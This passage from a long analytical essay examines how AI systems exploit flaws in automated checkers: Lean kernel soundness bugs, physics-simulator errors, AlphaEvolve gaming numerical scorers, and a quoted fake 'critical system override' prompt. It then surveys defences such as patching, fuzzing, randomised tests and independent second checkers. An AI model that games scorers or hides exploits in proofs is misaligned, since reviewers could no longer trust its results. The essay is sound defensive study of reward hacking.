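Nearly all of these results come from people who were looking for flaws. Stérin's agents were instructed to prove `False`, Selsam's finds came from adversarial testing, according to Lean's notes, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. Kumar knew his "disproof" was bogus and released it around the launch of his company, which uses a different proof checker that has itself been formally verified. The results measure the ability to exploit a kernel, not how often a model asked for an honest proof would submit an exploit.

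The acceptance rate for these exploits is close to 1 on an unpatched checker, but models' propensity to produce them is unknown and may be very low. Rute (2025) warned that AI systems might exploit Lean's quirks, including a true soundness bug, but said this had been rare as of December 2025. Training on Lean's verdicts could make such exploits more common, as it apparently did with the use of `apply?` by DeepSeek's prover. But even a capable model would first have to produce a kernel exploit during training, which is much harder than adding one tactic to a proof.

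### A wager on 48 hours of expert attention

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof could deceive experts for long. One, who bet that it could, does research in security and formal methods. The other writes metaprograms for Lean at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly significant result that meets these conditions:

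- The proof passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- They or others need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because it subtly misstates the problem.

Both expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI system to cheat, but they disagree about how long the deception would last.

The researcher argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to use Lean for reinforcement learning because it checks proofs automatically. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. If the companies also train their models against systems that monitor for cheating, the resulting models could be good at deceiving people too. People are poor at spotting malicious code by eye. The researcher also has little faith in supposedly safe foundations because security research has found attacks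 such as Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

The Lean programmer replies that an exploit built to pass one check tends to fail others. When someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel, and a script could apply the same test to every definition in a proof. Metaprograms that tamper with Lean have to use distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Any kernel exploit that passes comparator must be present in the exported file, which contains no executable code, so experts can safely examine it with any tool.

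The Collatz case favours the programmer, since reviewers of the file, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. But Kumar made little effort to hide the trick, and a surprising refutation of a famous conjecture invites suspicion. A model under pressure to get past reviewers would be more likely to hide an exploit in a believable proof of a result that mathematicians expect to be true.

The programmer's argument is also stronger for kernel exploits than for misstatements. A subtly wrong definition is valid Lean, so a script that looks for malformed objects would not find it, and the programmer admits to having analyzed such cases little. The terms count misstatements, so the researcher could win even if the kernel has no flaws.

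The programmer's other main worry is size, because a small exploit is much harder to find in a huge file than in a short one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean had run its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Two experts dividing the work would each have to read about 49 lines a second without a break to finish in 48 hours, so they would have to rely on automated checks for almost all of it.

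## Simulators and numerical scorers: reports of exploited errors

A simulator gives slightly wrong answers even when it works as intended, whereas Lean's kernel accepts a false theorem only if its programmers have made a mistake. Because a computer can't follow continuous motion, the simulator advances the world in finite time steps and divides surfaces and volumes into pieces. It also rounds numbers and replaces the complicated physics of touching bodies with a simple rule. The resulting errors are largest under particular conditions, such as very fast motion or very thin walls, and they recur whenever those conditions do, so a search can converge on them and a manual can describe them in a sentence.

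### Exploits by learners that had read nothing

Programs exploited errors in simulators well before anyone used language models to propose designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve software and simulated creatures. An evolutionary search repeatedly makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps those with the best scores, so its only information about the simulator comes from those scores.

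In one anecdote, creatures learned to exploit the simulator by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when the motion was fast. A weight on a spring shows why. If the weight oscillates $f$ times a second and the time step is $h$ seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

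$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2,$$

when the true factor is exactly 1. With a step of one millisecond, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten oscillations a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second.

Another simulator saved computing time by estimating how large a time step it could use for each creature. If the step was large enough, a creature's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells upward out of the ground, which gave the creature a free boost.

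*Specification gaming examples in AI* introduces a collection of cases from evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. In one, an evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator, which treated them as zero. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes another case, in which an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game found ways of moving that, in some runs, stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting. This is the kind of exploit one would expect from the theorem on imperfect world models.

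None of these learners had pretraining text to recall, so an exploited simulator error isn't by itself evidence of recall. Even a close match between an exploit and the documentation proves little, because a search without prior information can also find the conditions that cause trouble for ordinary users. The twitching creatures and the sinking cells, for example, match two warnings in DART's troubleshooting checklist, about time steps that are too large and contacts that inject energy. Timing is more informative, because a generator that recalled an error could exploit it in its first proposal, while a search without prior information needs scores to guide it.

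### Floating solar panels

The most detailed recent case with a language model comes from Google. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for solar panel arrangements that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof. They started from a 2012 study whose simulation code is on GitHub. A coding agent called Antigravity received the study as a PDF, found the code and reproduced the main results.

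The search used a system called ERA, in which a language model reads an earlier program and its results, then writes a modified version. Each program outputs a list of triangles, which are the panels. The simulator divides every panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals between sunrise and sunset on a June day in Boston, it traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. Otherwise, the cell absorbs an amount of light that depends on the angle. The score is the energy collected over the day, including energy from light that reaches a panel after one reflection.

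The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel. They included panels floating in mid-air near the top of the permitted volume, which let light pass underneath. The simulator models light but not gravity, so the search had exploited an omission more than a numerical error. The energy figures for the floating panels may have been right. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a patch. The patched scorer starts from the triangles that touch the ground and moves to any triangle that shares a corner with one it has already reached. It heavily penalizes any design with triangles it can't reach.

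When the search resumed, it produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. Several panels in a stack could collect the same sunlight because the ray tracer missed the shadows that upper panels cast on lower ones. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's floating-point checks for solid boundaries. They don't give the exact mechanism, but ray tracers commonly ignore any surface very close to the start of a ray, since rounding could otherwise make a panel shade itself. A second panel within that distance would then cast no shadow. The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels. They also had to enforce the limits of the permitted volume, because the search had placed structures outside it, where they avoided shadows.

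With these patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel. Even a search that could use panels with 20 times the flat panel's area did no better, so the original factor of four was far above anything found with the patched simulator. The best design beat the best 2012 design by only 2.9%. A remaining error in the ray tracer could account for a margin that small, and Brenner and colleagues report no check of the design in a second simulator.

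The researchers don't say whether anyone had documented either flaw. Their published prompt gives the language model a function to fill in, the format for the triangles and the limits of the permitted volume, but not the simulator's source code. That code was public, so the model could have seen it in training. But the model could have produced floating panels without having seen the code, because nothing in the original score discouraged them. The best of these designs was the search's 104th candidate, so the model had plenty of earlier scores to learn from.

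The slivers are slightly more suggestive of knowledge from pretraining, because nearly touching surfaces are a familiar problem in computer graphics, and a model could know about it without having read about this simulator. But the slivers appeared only after the first patch, and a model that recalled the weakness could have used it from the start. Feedback from the scores explains both exploits well enough.

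The case also shows that limiting the search does little to prevent exploits when each proposal builds on earlier scores. The later searches tried only about 200 candidates each, and the first search reached its best floating design within about 100. An accepted exploit became more likely as the search went on, as it did with the models that kept their memory between games of Wordle.

### Programs that fooled numerical scorers

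Mathematicians who search for extreme examples often use a numerical scorer, which has some of the same weaknesses as a simulator. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions.

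Their first problem was to find how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, for every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. As a simplified example, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at ten evenly spaced points. If the curve has height 1 within 0.001 of each point and height 0 everywhere else, its area is 0.02, but the scorer's estimate is 1.

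In this case a cheat was easy to recognise, because mathematicians had already proved that the true value is at most 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width if they tried the problem again. A computer can integrate these exactly, and the same restriction had worked on similar problems.

Another of their problems, which is better evidence about recall, asks for the smallest possible number of triangles in a network with a given share of its possible connections. The answers form a curve, which AlphaEvolve had to approach from above by proposing 100 networks. The scorer plotted each network as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed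 its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a smaller area than the one under the true curve.

The researchers deliberately told AlphaEvolve only to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what problem it was solving. The language model was therefore unlikely to draw on anything published about this problem or its scorer. As with the evolved creatures, the scores were enough to guide the search to the error.

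Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, gives another example in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The scorer accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place.

Some of these exploits don't involve numerical error. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that measures progress in a step-by-step procedure for simplifying geometric shapes. In the first few runs, the programs cheated by using a count of the objects the procedure had created so far. This count grows as the procedure runs, so it can look like progress even when the shape isn't getting simpler.

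One AlphaEvolve exploit does seem to draw on pretraining text. In a side experiment, the system wrote questions for weaker language models that were playing characters in logic puzzles. In comments on *math discovery at scale*, readers quote the best question, which announces that "a critical system override is now in effect" and orders the character to answer truthfully. People had been publishing such fake system notices for years, and one of the 14 known exploit families in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues works the same way. A search guided only by scores could have refined the wording, but it is hard to see how it would have found this convention without a language model that had read examples.

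### Scores that err on the safe side

Tao advises assuming that the system will find any leniency in the scorer. He recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number. Where a measurement is uncertain, the score should use the worst case. As long as its bounds are correct, a scorer built this way can't overvalue a bad proposal, whatever the generator knows, though it may undervalue some good ones.

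In the triangle problem, for example, removing connections from a network can't create triangles, and adding connections can create only a limited number. Each proposed network therefore gives a guaranteed upper limit for the curve on both sides of its point. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with these limits, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the shape only at certain moments could miss it passing through a wall between those moments. Georgiev and colleagues counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, this guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below their best estimate of 1.84. The guaranteed volume was still above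 the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

Exact checking is often too slow to use on every proposal. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) therefore searched with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and certified the result afterwards. The researchers rounded the solution to fractions, recomputed everything exactly and replaced each logarithm with a bound that could not overstate the result. Results from physics engines can rarely be certified this way, because nobody has proved a limit on how far a simulated collision can differ from a real one.

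### A flaw described in an engine's manual

A generator can recall a simulator error only if someone has written it down. Nvidia, for example, warns in the documentation for its physics engine PhysX that bodies created in overlap may separate violently, and names a setting that limits the speed of separation (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*). The evolved creatures that sank into the ground got their boost from the same kind of correction for overlap in a different simulator.

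Zhou and colleagues measured how often such events affect tests of robot-control models. Their software records every time step and flags objects that start moving faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. It can also replay a trial with only one setting changed. In one trial, a robot put a can in a basket and let go. The can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one time step and flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

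PhysX had detected a false overlap between the can and the basket. When it calculates the distance between two objects, it treats very small triangles as having no area. In version 5.3.1, the cutoff is about 1.7 square centimetres, which is large enough to affect pieces of a thin wall. In the trials that the researchers traced, the engine typically reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between pieces that were 1.5 centimetres apart, then removed the whole overlap in one step. Version 5.4.0 uses a far smaller cutoff, and with that value the traced false contacts disappeared.

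The problem was concentrated in five tasks that involve putting objects in thin-walled containers. These are the results for two models:

| Success rate on the five tasks | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Affected trials replayed with a speed limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| New trials, original engine | 89 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| New trials, smaller cutoff | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

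The net change from 83.1% to 87.3% combines errors in both directions. In the replays, 21 of LingBot-VA's failures became successes, and ten of its 216 successes became failures. So nearly 5% of the successes were probably false accepts, in which the engine's error had helped the robot. The effect was much smaller outside these tasks. The software flagged 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 trials over the full set of 50 tasks, and only seven of 700 trials on two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually.

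The robot models showed no sign of exploiting the error. It hurt them more often than it helped, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so these figures show how often the flaw changes results without deliberate exploitation. A generator that exploited it could do much better on a task that rewarded speed or distance. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket with no robot present, PhysX threw it from 91% of them and MuJoCo from 5%.

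The manual describes the violent separation used in this exploit but not the cutoff behind the false contacts. A generator with only the manual's information would have to start with visibly overlapping bodies, which a simple check of the starting scene could reject. If it also had information about the cutoff, it could get the same push from a scene with no overlap. The cutoff has now been published too, and the robot benchmark was still using the older version of PhysX when Zhou and colleagues audited it.

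### How to test for recall of a simulator error

AlphaEvolve's record on known mathematical problems suggests that recall would appear as a strong first proposal that disappears when the model can't recognise the problem. For one classical inequality, the system proposed the correct function, a bell curve, immediately or within two rounds. Tao reports that the researchers had to disguise such problems heavily before it proposed anything else. The language models didn't seem to connect another inequality, presented in an unfamiliar form, with its published solution, and the search reached 1.508, short of the true value of about 1.568. The second problem is also harder, so the disguise may not explain the whole difference. Both cases involve remembered answers, not remembered flaws in a checker.

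None of the simulator cases above isolates recall from pretraining, because the generators received scores as they worked. To isolate it, researchers could ask a language model to arrange a can, a basket and a weak spring so that the can travels as far as possible. The model would get one attempt, with no source code, documentation or feedback. Half of the prompts would name PhysX as the simulator, and the other half would name MuJoCo. The researchers would count the proposals in which bodies overlap at the start.

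A model that creates overlaps by accident should do so equally often for both engines. If it created them mainly for PhysX, it would be using knowledge of that engine. A test with 2,000 proposals for each engine would be enough to detect rates of 1% for PhysX and 0.2% for MuJoCo, since chance would rarely produce the resulting difference of about 20 overlapping scenes to four.

The model might still have worked out the exploit from a general understanding of how PhysX handles contact. To test this, a third set of prompts could describe PhysX's contact handling neutrally, without naming the engine. If the description produced overlaps as often as the name did, reasoning would be enough to explain them, but if only the name had an effect, recall would be the better explanation. Running the test on a model before any reinforcement learning would rule out habits learned from simulators' scores.

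The researchers could also compare models trained before and after Zhou and colleagues published the cutoff for small triangles. They would ban overlapping starts and count scenes that rest the can against a thin wall made of small pieces. Before using the audit's date as the dividing line, they would have to check whether the PhysX 5.4.0 release notes had already mentioned the change.

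## Ways to make a checker independent again

PhysX 5.4.0 removed the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced, but the robot benchmark was still running the older version when they audited it. Other remedies for a flawed checker also work only if people apply them, and they work better against some exploits than others. A generator may recall an exploit, read about it at run time, work it out or learn it by reinforcement, and a remedy that blocks one of these routes may not block the others.

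### Patching

A patch reduces an exploit's acceptance rate to zero. The generator may still produce the exploit from memory or habit, but the exploit no longer works, so a patch is effective against all four routes. But each patch fixes only one flaw, and only where people install it.

A patch also makes the flaw public, because maintainers usually publish an explanation with the fix, and often a file that triggers the bug. Anyone who stays on the old version is then running a checker with a documented exploit. Even a short delay can matter, since the Collatz "disproof" passed a copy of nanoda, an alternative checker for Lean, that was one week out of date.

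Fixing one flaw can leave a checker open to the next. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning exploit in two training runs, exploitation resumed only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Something similar happened to Lean in the summer of 2026. The fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs came out on 22 and 28 July. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list three further soundness faults and one possible fault. Version 4.33.1 fixed Selsam's three flaws on 21 August, before the September release that describes them at length. That makes at least eight faults in 30 days. The count doesn't mean that the kernel was getting worse, because people were looking unusually hard, but nobody who installed the July patches could have known how many flaws were left.

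Lean's developers also guarded against flaws they hadn't yet found. One of Selsam's flaws had allowed a recursor whose type and computation rule didn't match. The developers repaired the cache that caused it and then, as The Lean Language Reference explains, added a check that rejects any such recursor, however it arises. A model that had learned from old exploits to use such a recursor could no longer do so, even if a new bug produced one. Judging models are harder to repair in this way because their flaws aren't in identifiable lines of code.

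### Fuzzing a checker before use

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to find the ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers that supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The method compares the checker a team plans to use with a stricter version. A script takes tasks with known answers and generates particular kinds of completions, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. If the planned checker accepts a completion that the stricter one rejects, someone should investigate why.

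Ray wrote checkers with deliberate flaws, then added checks one by one and counted how many wrong completions still passed:

| What the checker grades | Accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 100 of 120 | 28 (answer must be marked as final), 28 (no contradictory answers), 0 (numbers must match closely) |
| Requests to use a software tool | 437 of 500 | 374 (right tool), 187 (right values), 124 (no extra fields), 62 (no duplicate fields), 0 (exact format) |
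| Programs | 55 of 100 | 26 (printed output doesn't count), 0 (hidden tests) |

The zeros aren't surprising, because Ray designed the added checks to reject these kinds of mistake. Tests of existing software are more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct number appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. Ray treats this as a difference between two rules for what counts as an answer, not clearly a bug. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool requests, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its false-accept rate alone would be misleading.

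Ray also ran a simple search that kept and modified whatever the mathematics checker rewarded. With the flawed checker, the average reward reached 0.97, though only 15% of the answers were correct by the stricter standard. With the strict checker, reward and correctness were both 0.76.

The main objection is that a fuzzer of this sort finds only the kinds of flaw its author thought of. Authors get their ideas from the same bug lists and papers that a generator may have read, so fuzzing should work best against recalled exploits and worst against exploits a capable model works out for itself. A team can also tell a strong model to attack the checker, as Selsam did with Lean's kernel. This tests for more kinds of flaw, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the attack was at least as thorough as the search the generator will later run. For example, Stérin's agents found no proof of `False`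 in Lean's official kernel, but others found several a few months later.

### Secrecy, rebuilding and disguise

A team can also keep its checker private, or rebuild the harness so that published tricks no longer work. Either change makes what the generator remembers from pretraining less useful, and withholding the code also keeps an agent from reading it at run time. A private checker may still share flaws with public ones, as the judges Iyengar tested did.

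The standard objection to keeping a checker secret comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, and engineers have since extended the principle to security in general. Many people handle a system over its lifetime, and a secret design is hard to replace once it leaks. A leaked test harness could end up in the next model's training text. Secrecy also stops outsiders who would have reported flaws from finding them. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam could examine Lean's kernel because its code is public.

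The checker's verdicts leak information too. In another of Ray's experiments, a search that saw only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool requests. These figures overstate how fast secrecy fails, because the search drew from a fixed pool of templates. If its attempts were independent, about three-quarters of the mathematics templates must have been exploits. A generator with many more options would need more attempts, but any generator that sees verdicts can learn from them.

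Kerckhoffs's principle does allow secrets, provided they are small and easy to change, like the key to a cipher. A checker can have something similar if it makes random choices after the proposal arrives. Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of possible inputs. If the harness draws 500 fresh inputs at random, the program passes all of them with probability

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007.$$

The team can publish everything about this method except the result of the draw. Helff and colleagues applied the same principle by renaming puzzles, and shortcuts didn't spread in the copy of the model they trained on the renamed puzzles.

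The team can vary a simulator's time step. For the weight that oscillated ten times a second under Euler's method, halving the one-millisecond step cuts the energy gain from about 51-fold each second to about sevenfold. If a design's score changes that much when the step changes, the score probably comes from numerical error. Rerunning every accepted design at a smaller step takes more computing time, but it doesn't require knowing which error the design exploits.

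Random inputs don't stop an exploit that works on every input, such as an early exit or an object that compares equal to everything. The team has to block those by rebuilding the harness so that the submitted program runs in its own process and other code compares the outputs. Fresh inputs also don't stop a generator from learning which cases a checker consistently leaves untested. If the random inputs never include an empty list, the generator can learn that empty lists don't matter.

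### Why Lean needed a stricter judge

Adding a second checker is the best-documented remedy, and most of the documentation comes from Lean. It begins with *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), which shows how one line can make Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0, because 1 × 0 is 0. The file compiles, passes a recheck by the kernel and shows no suspicious axioms. A second kernel wouldn't have solved this problem. Rute asked for an official tool that would check exported proofs, track their axioms and compare each theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

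Comparator, a tool from the non-profit that develops Lean, does all three. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user writes a file called Challenge that contains the theorem without a real proof, and the untrusted party supplies a file called Solution.

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can change, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
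3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
4. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel.

This stops most of the tricks that trained provers used, including missing theorems, changed statements, invented axioms and redefined symbols, whether the prover recalled them or learned them through training. But it can't help with a badly chosen challenge. Suppose the user asks for a statement that is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, hoping for an answer of "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Lean's developers recommend an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver gets to fill in a definition.

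Comparator relies only on Lean's official kernel unless the user also turns on nanoda, which is off in the sample configuration. According to the documentation, users who run both no longer have to assume that Lean's kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two is.

### Nanoda, lean4lean and the arena

Writing a checker in a different programming language doesn't make it independent if it copies the original's logic. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself, but according to its page on the Lean Kernel Arena, it derives directly from the official C++ kernel, probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and isn't really independent. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust as a separate implementation of Lean's rules.

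The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs checkers on the same set of proofs, some valid and some not. Joachim Breitner counted five checkers there in February 2026, in Rute's forum thread. A copy of the site from late November has 36 entries, including programs written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Nine of them accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. Six accepted the same one, which tests how a checker builds recursors for nested types.

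The 36 entries aren't all independent. Several have near-identical names, and the site has also hosted sonanoda, an experimental fork of nanoda. The tests are also public, so an author can keep fixing a checker until it passes all 97, just as an analyst can keep adjusting a conclusion until it passes a reused holdout set. A perfect score in the arena is therefore good evidence that a checker lacks the known flaws, but weak evidence about unknown ones.

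### What two checkers are worth

If two checkers each wrongly pass one bad proposal in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, one bad proposal in a million gets past both. Out of ten million bad proposals, the first checker would wrongly pass 10,000, and the second would wrongly pass ten of those.

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it accepts bad proposals that the first has already accepted. If each checker accepts one bad proposal in 1,000, and the second accepts a fifth of those that pass the first, one in 5,000 gets past both. That is 200 times the rate for unrelated errors. Checkers written by different people can still make related errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write programs to the same specification and ran all the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent,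 because different people found the same cases difficult.

If a generator knows a flaw in each checker and can put both exploits into one proposal, both checkers will accept it. The joint false-accept rate is then at least the rate at which the generator writes such proposals. Suppose each checker alone accepts one bad proposal in 1,000, and one bad proposal in 10,000 contains both exploits. The second checker then accepts at least a tenth of the bad proposals that the first accepts, compared with one in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated.

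By the earlier bound on information, a generator needs about ten bits of information about a checker's errors to raise a limit of one in 1,000 to certainty, and about 20 bits for two such checkers with unrelated errors. Adding a second checker therefore doubles the information the generator needs. This helps if such information is scarce, but not if both checkers' bug lists are in the training text.

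### Which flaws the Lean checkers shared

The 2026 bugs show how this worked in practice. The second column gives the result when the official kernel reads an exported proof, which is how Comparator uses it.

| Flaw and date of first fix | Official kernel, exported proof | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque definitions (22 July) | Not fooled | Not reported | Not reported |
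| Phantom parameters, the Collatz bug (28 July) | Fooled | Didn't share the flaw, but an old version had another that the same proof used | Shared the flaw |
| Failure to recognise some propositions by their type level (10 August) | Fooled | Caught it, the release notes imply | Not reported |
| Cache that depended on the order of comparisons (21 August) | Fooled | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
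| Faulty test for propositions (21 August) | Fooled | Fooled | Believed not to share it |
| Overflowing reference count (21 August) | Not reported | Not affected | Probably exposed, because it runs on Lean's runtime |

Nanoda shared one of the five official-kernel flaws for which its result is known or implied. The two kernels are clearly not copies of each other, and having nanoda as a second checker is far better than having none. Still, the shared flaw is a reason to qualify the claim in Hindustan Times that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Five flaws are a small sample, and because searchers concentrated on the official kernel, nobody knows how many of nanoda's own flaws the official kernel would have caught.

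Lean4lean missed the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, according to the Lean developers' account in skybrian. But it apparently lacked the flaw that nanoda shared in the test for propositions, so even a closely related checker can catch something that a more independent one misses. No flaw in the table is known to have affected all three checkers.

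A combined exploit probably could have gotten past all three checkers. Kumar's file got past both the official kernel and the old nanoda, and lean4lean would presumably have accepted it too, since it had the same gap as the official kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, this kind of bug is well suited to combined exploits because it leaves a place in the proof for an exploit against another checker. The Lean developers point out that the attack still needed a different bug in each of two implementations. They recommend keeping both checkers up to date, which would have stopped the attack.

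Some flaws are in the software or hardware that the kernel depends on. Older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library that Lean uses for large numbers, contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. A checker with its own arithmetic would catch these, but two otherwise unrelated checkers that both used GMP might not. Checkers that share a compiler or processor might likewise miss errors caused by its flaws.

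### Where a second checker belongs

Speed used to be a strong argument against second checkers. On the arena, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check Lean's main mathematical library, nanoda takes 16 and the fastest entry takes about one. It is easy to check one important proof with several kernels.

Training may involve millions of short proofs, and in Rute's thread, Bailey argued that rechecking everything a proof depends on suits high-profile results but not training loops. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a fast checking tool, assumes that Lean's environment behaves correctly and refers users with untrusted code to slower, isolated tools. A prover trained against a fast checker can therefore learn to exploit loopholes that a slower one would close.

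If the slow checker stays out of training, the prover gets no verdicts from it and can't learn its flaws by reinforcement. Any proof that passes the fast checker and fails the slow one also exposes a bug in one of them, which is the use of independent kernels that Lean (2026) emphasises in slides from June. But once the team adds the slow checker's rejections to the reward, the prover can learn to get past both. Using the slow checker to select among finished proofs leaks much less information about it than training on it does.

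Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the theorem doesn't answer the intended question. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, discussed OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. He said community members had checked the proof with verifiers they built themselves, and it passed. Mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

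Outside proof assistants, second checkers are usually less independent. Test suites written from the same specification may omit the same cases, and a second judging model may accept many of the same wrong answers as the first. Simulators can differ more. PhysX usually threw the resting can and MuJoCo rarely did, so a second engine would have exposed most of the false contacts.

### Removing the descriptions from training text

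The remedies so far change the checker. A developer could instead remove descriptions of the checker's flaws from the generator's pretraining text, which is the only remedy aimed directly at the generator's recall of them.

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat text.

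Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge and found that filtering individual words or fragments did less damage to other capabilities than discarding whole documents. A similar filter for checkers could delete only the paragraph of a release note that describes an exploit.

Descriptions of a checker's flaws may be harder to filter out of pretraining data than knowledge about biological weapons. Making a biological weapon takes a large body of connected knowledge, so a filter can miss some pages and still keep the model from learning enough. An exploit may need only one fact, such as the name of a feature that the kernel doesn't check. A single missed forum post could supply it, though a model may not retain something it has read only once. The filter also has to find descriptions scattered through issue trackers, commit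 messages and test files, where they look much like ordinary bug reports. If the checker is open source, its code also contains the flaw.

Models can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model inferred that the unnamed city was Paris and could answer other questions about it without seeing the distances again. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. Working out an early-exit exploit requires much less inference, since programming manuals explain exit codes and no developer would remove those manuals from the training data. Filtering is more likely to work against long, unusual exploits, such as a proof that combines `Cardinal.toNat` with `apply?`.

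Filtering also doesn't control what a generator reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Similarly, a coding agent with web access can look up the bug list that its developer removed from the training data, so the developer would also have to block those pages at run time. Reinforcement learning would still be a problem, because a model can learn an exploit from a checker's verdicts without ever having read about it.

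Filtering would also hurt defenders, because a model that knows how test harnesses fail can write better ones. Stérin gave agents lists of past bugs to help them find new ones. Developers could train two models, a filtered one to generate proposals and an unfiltered one to attack and repair checkers, but that is expensive for a general-purpose model, and users would have to keep the two roles apart. Maintainers shouldn't respond by publishing fewer warnings, because users rely on them.

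### Checkers with a correctness proof

The most ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker has no flaws. If the proof covers every part of the checker that matters, the generator has no flaws to recall, read about, work out or learn.

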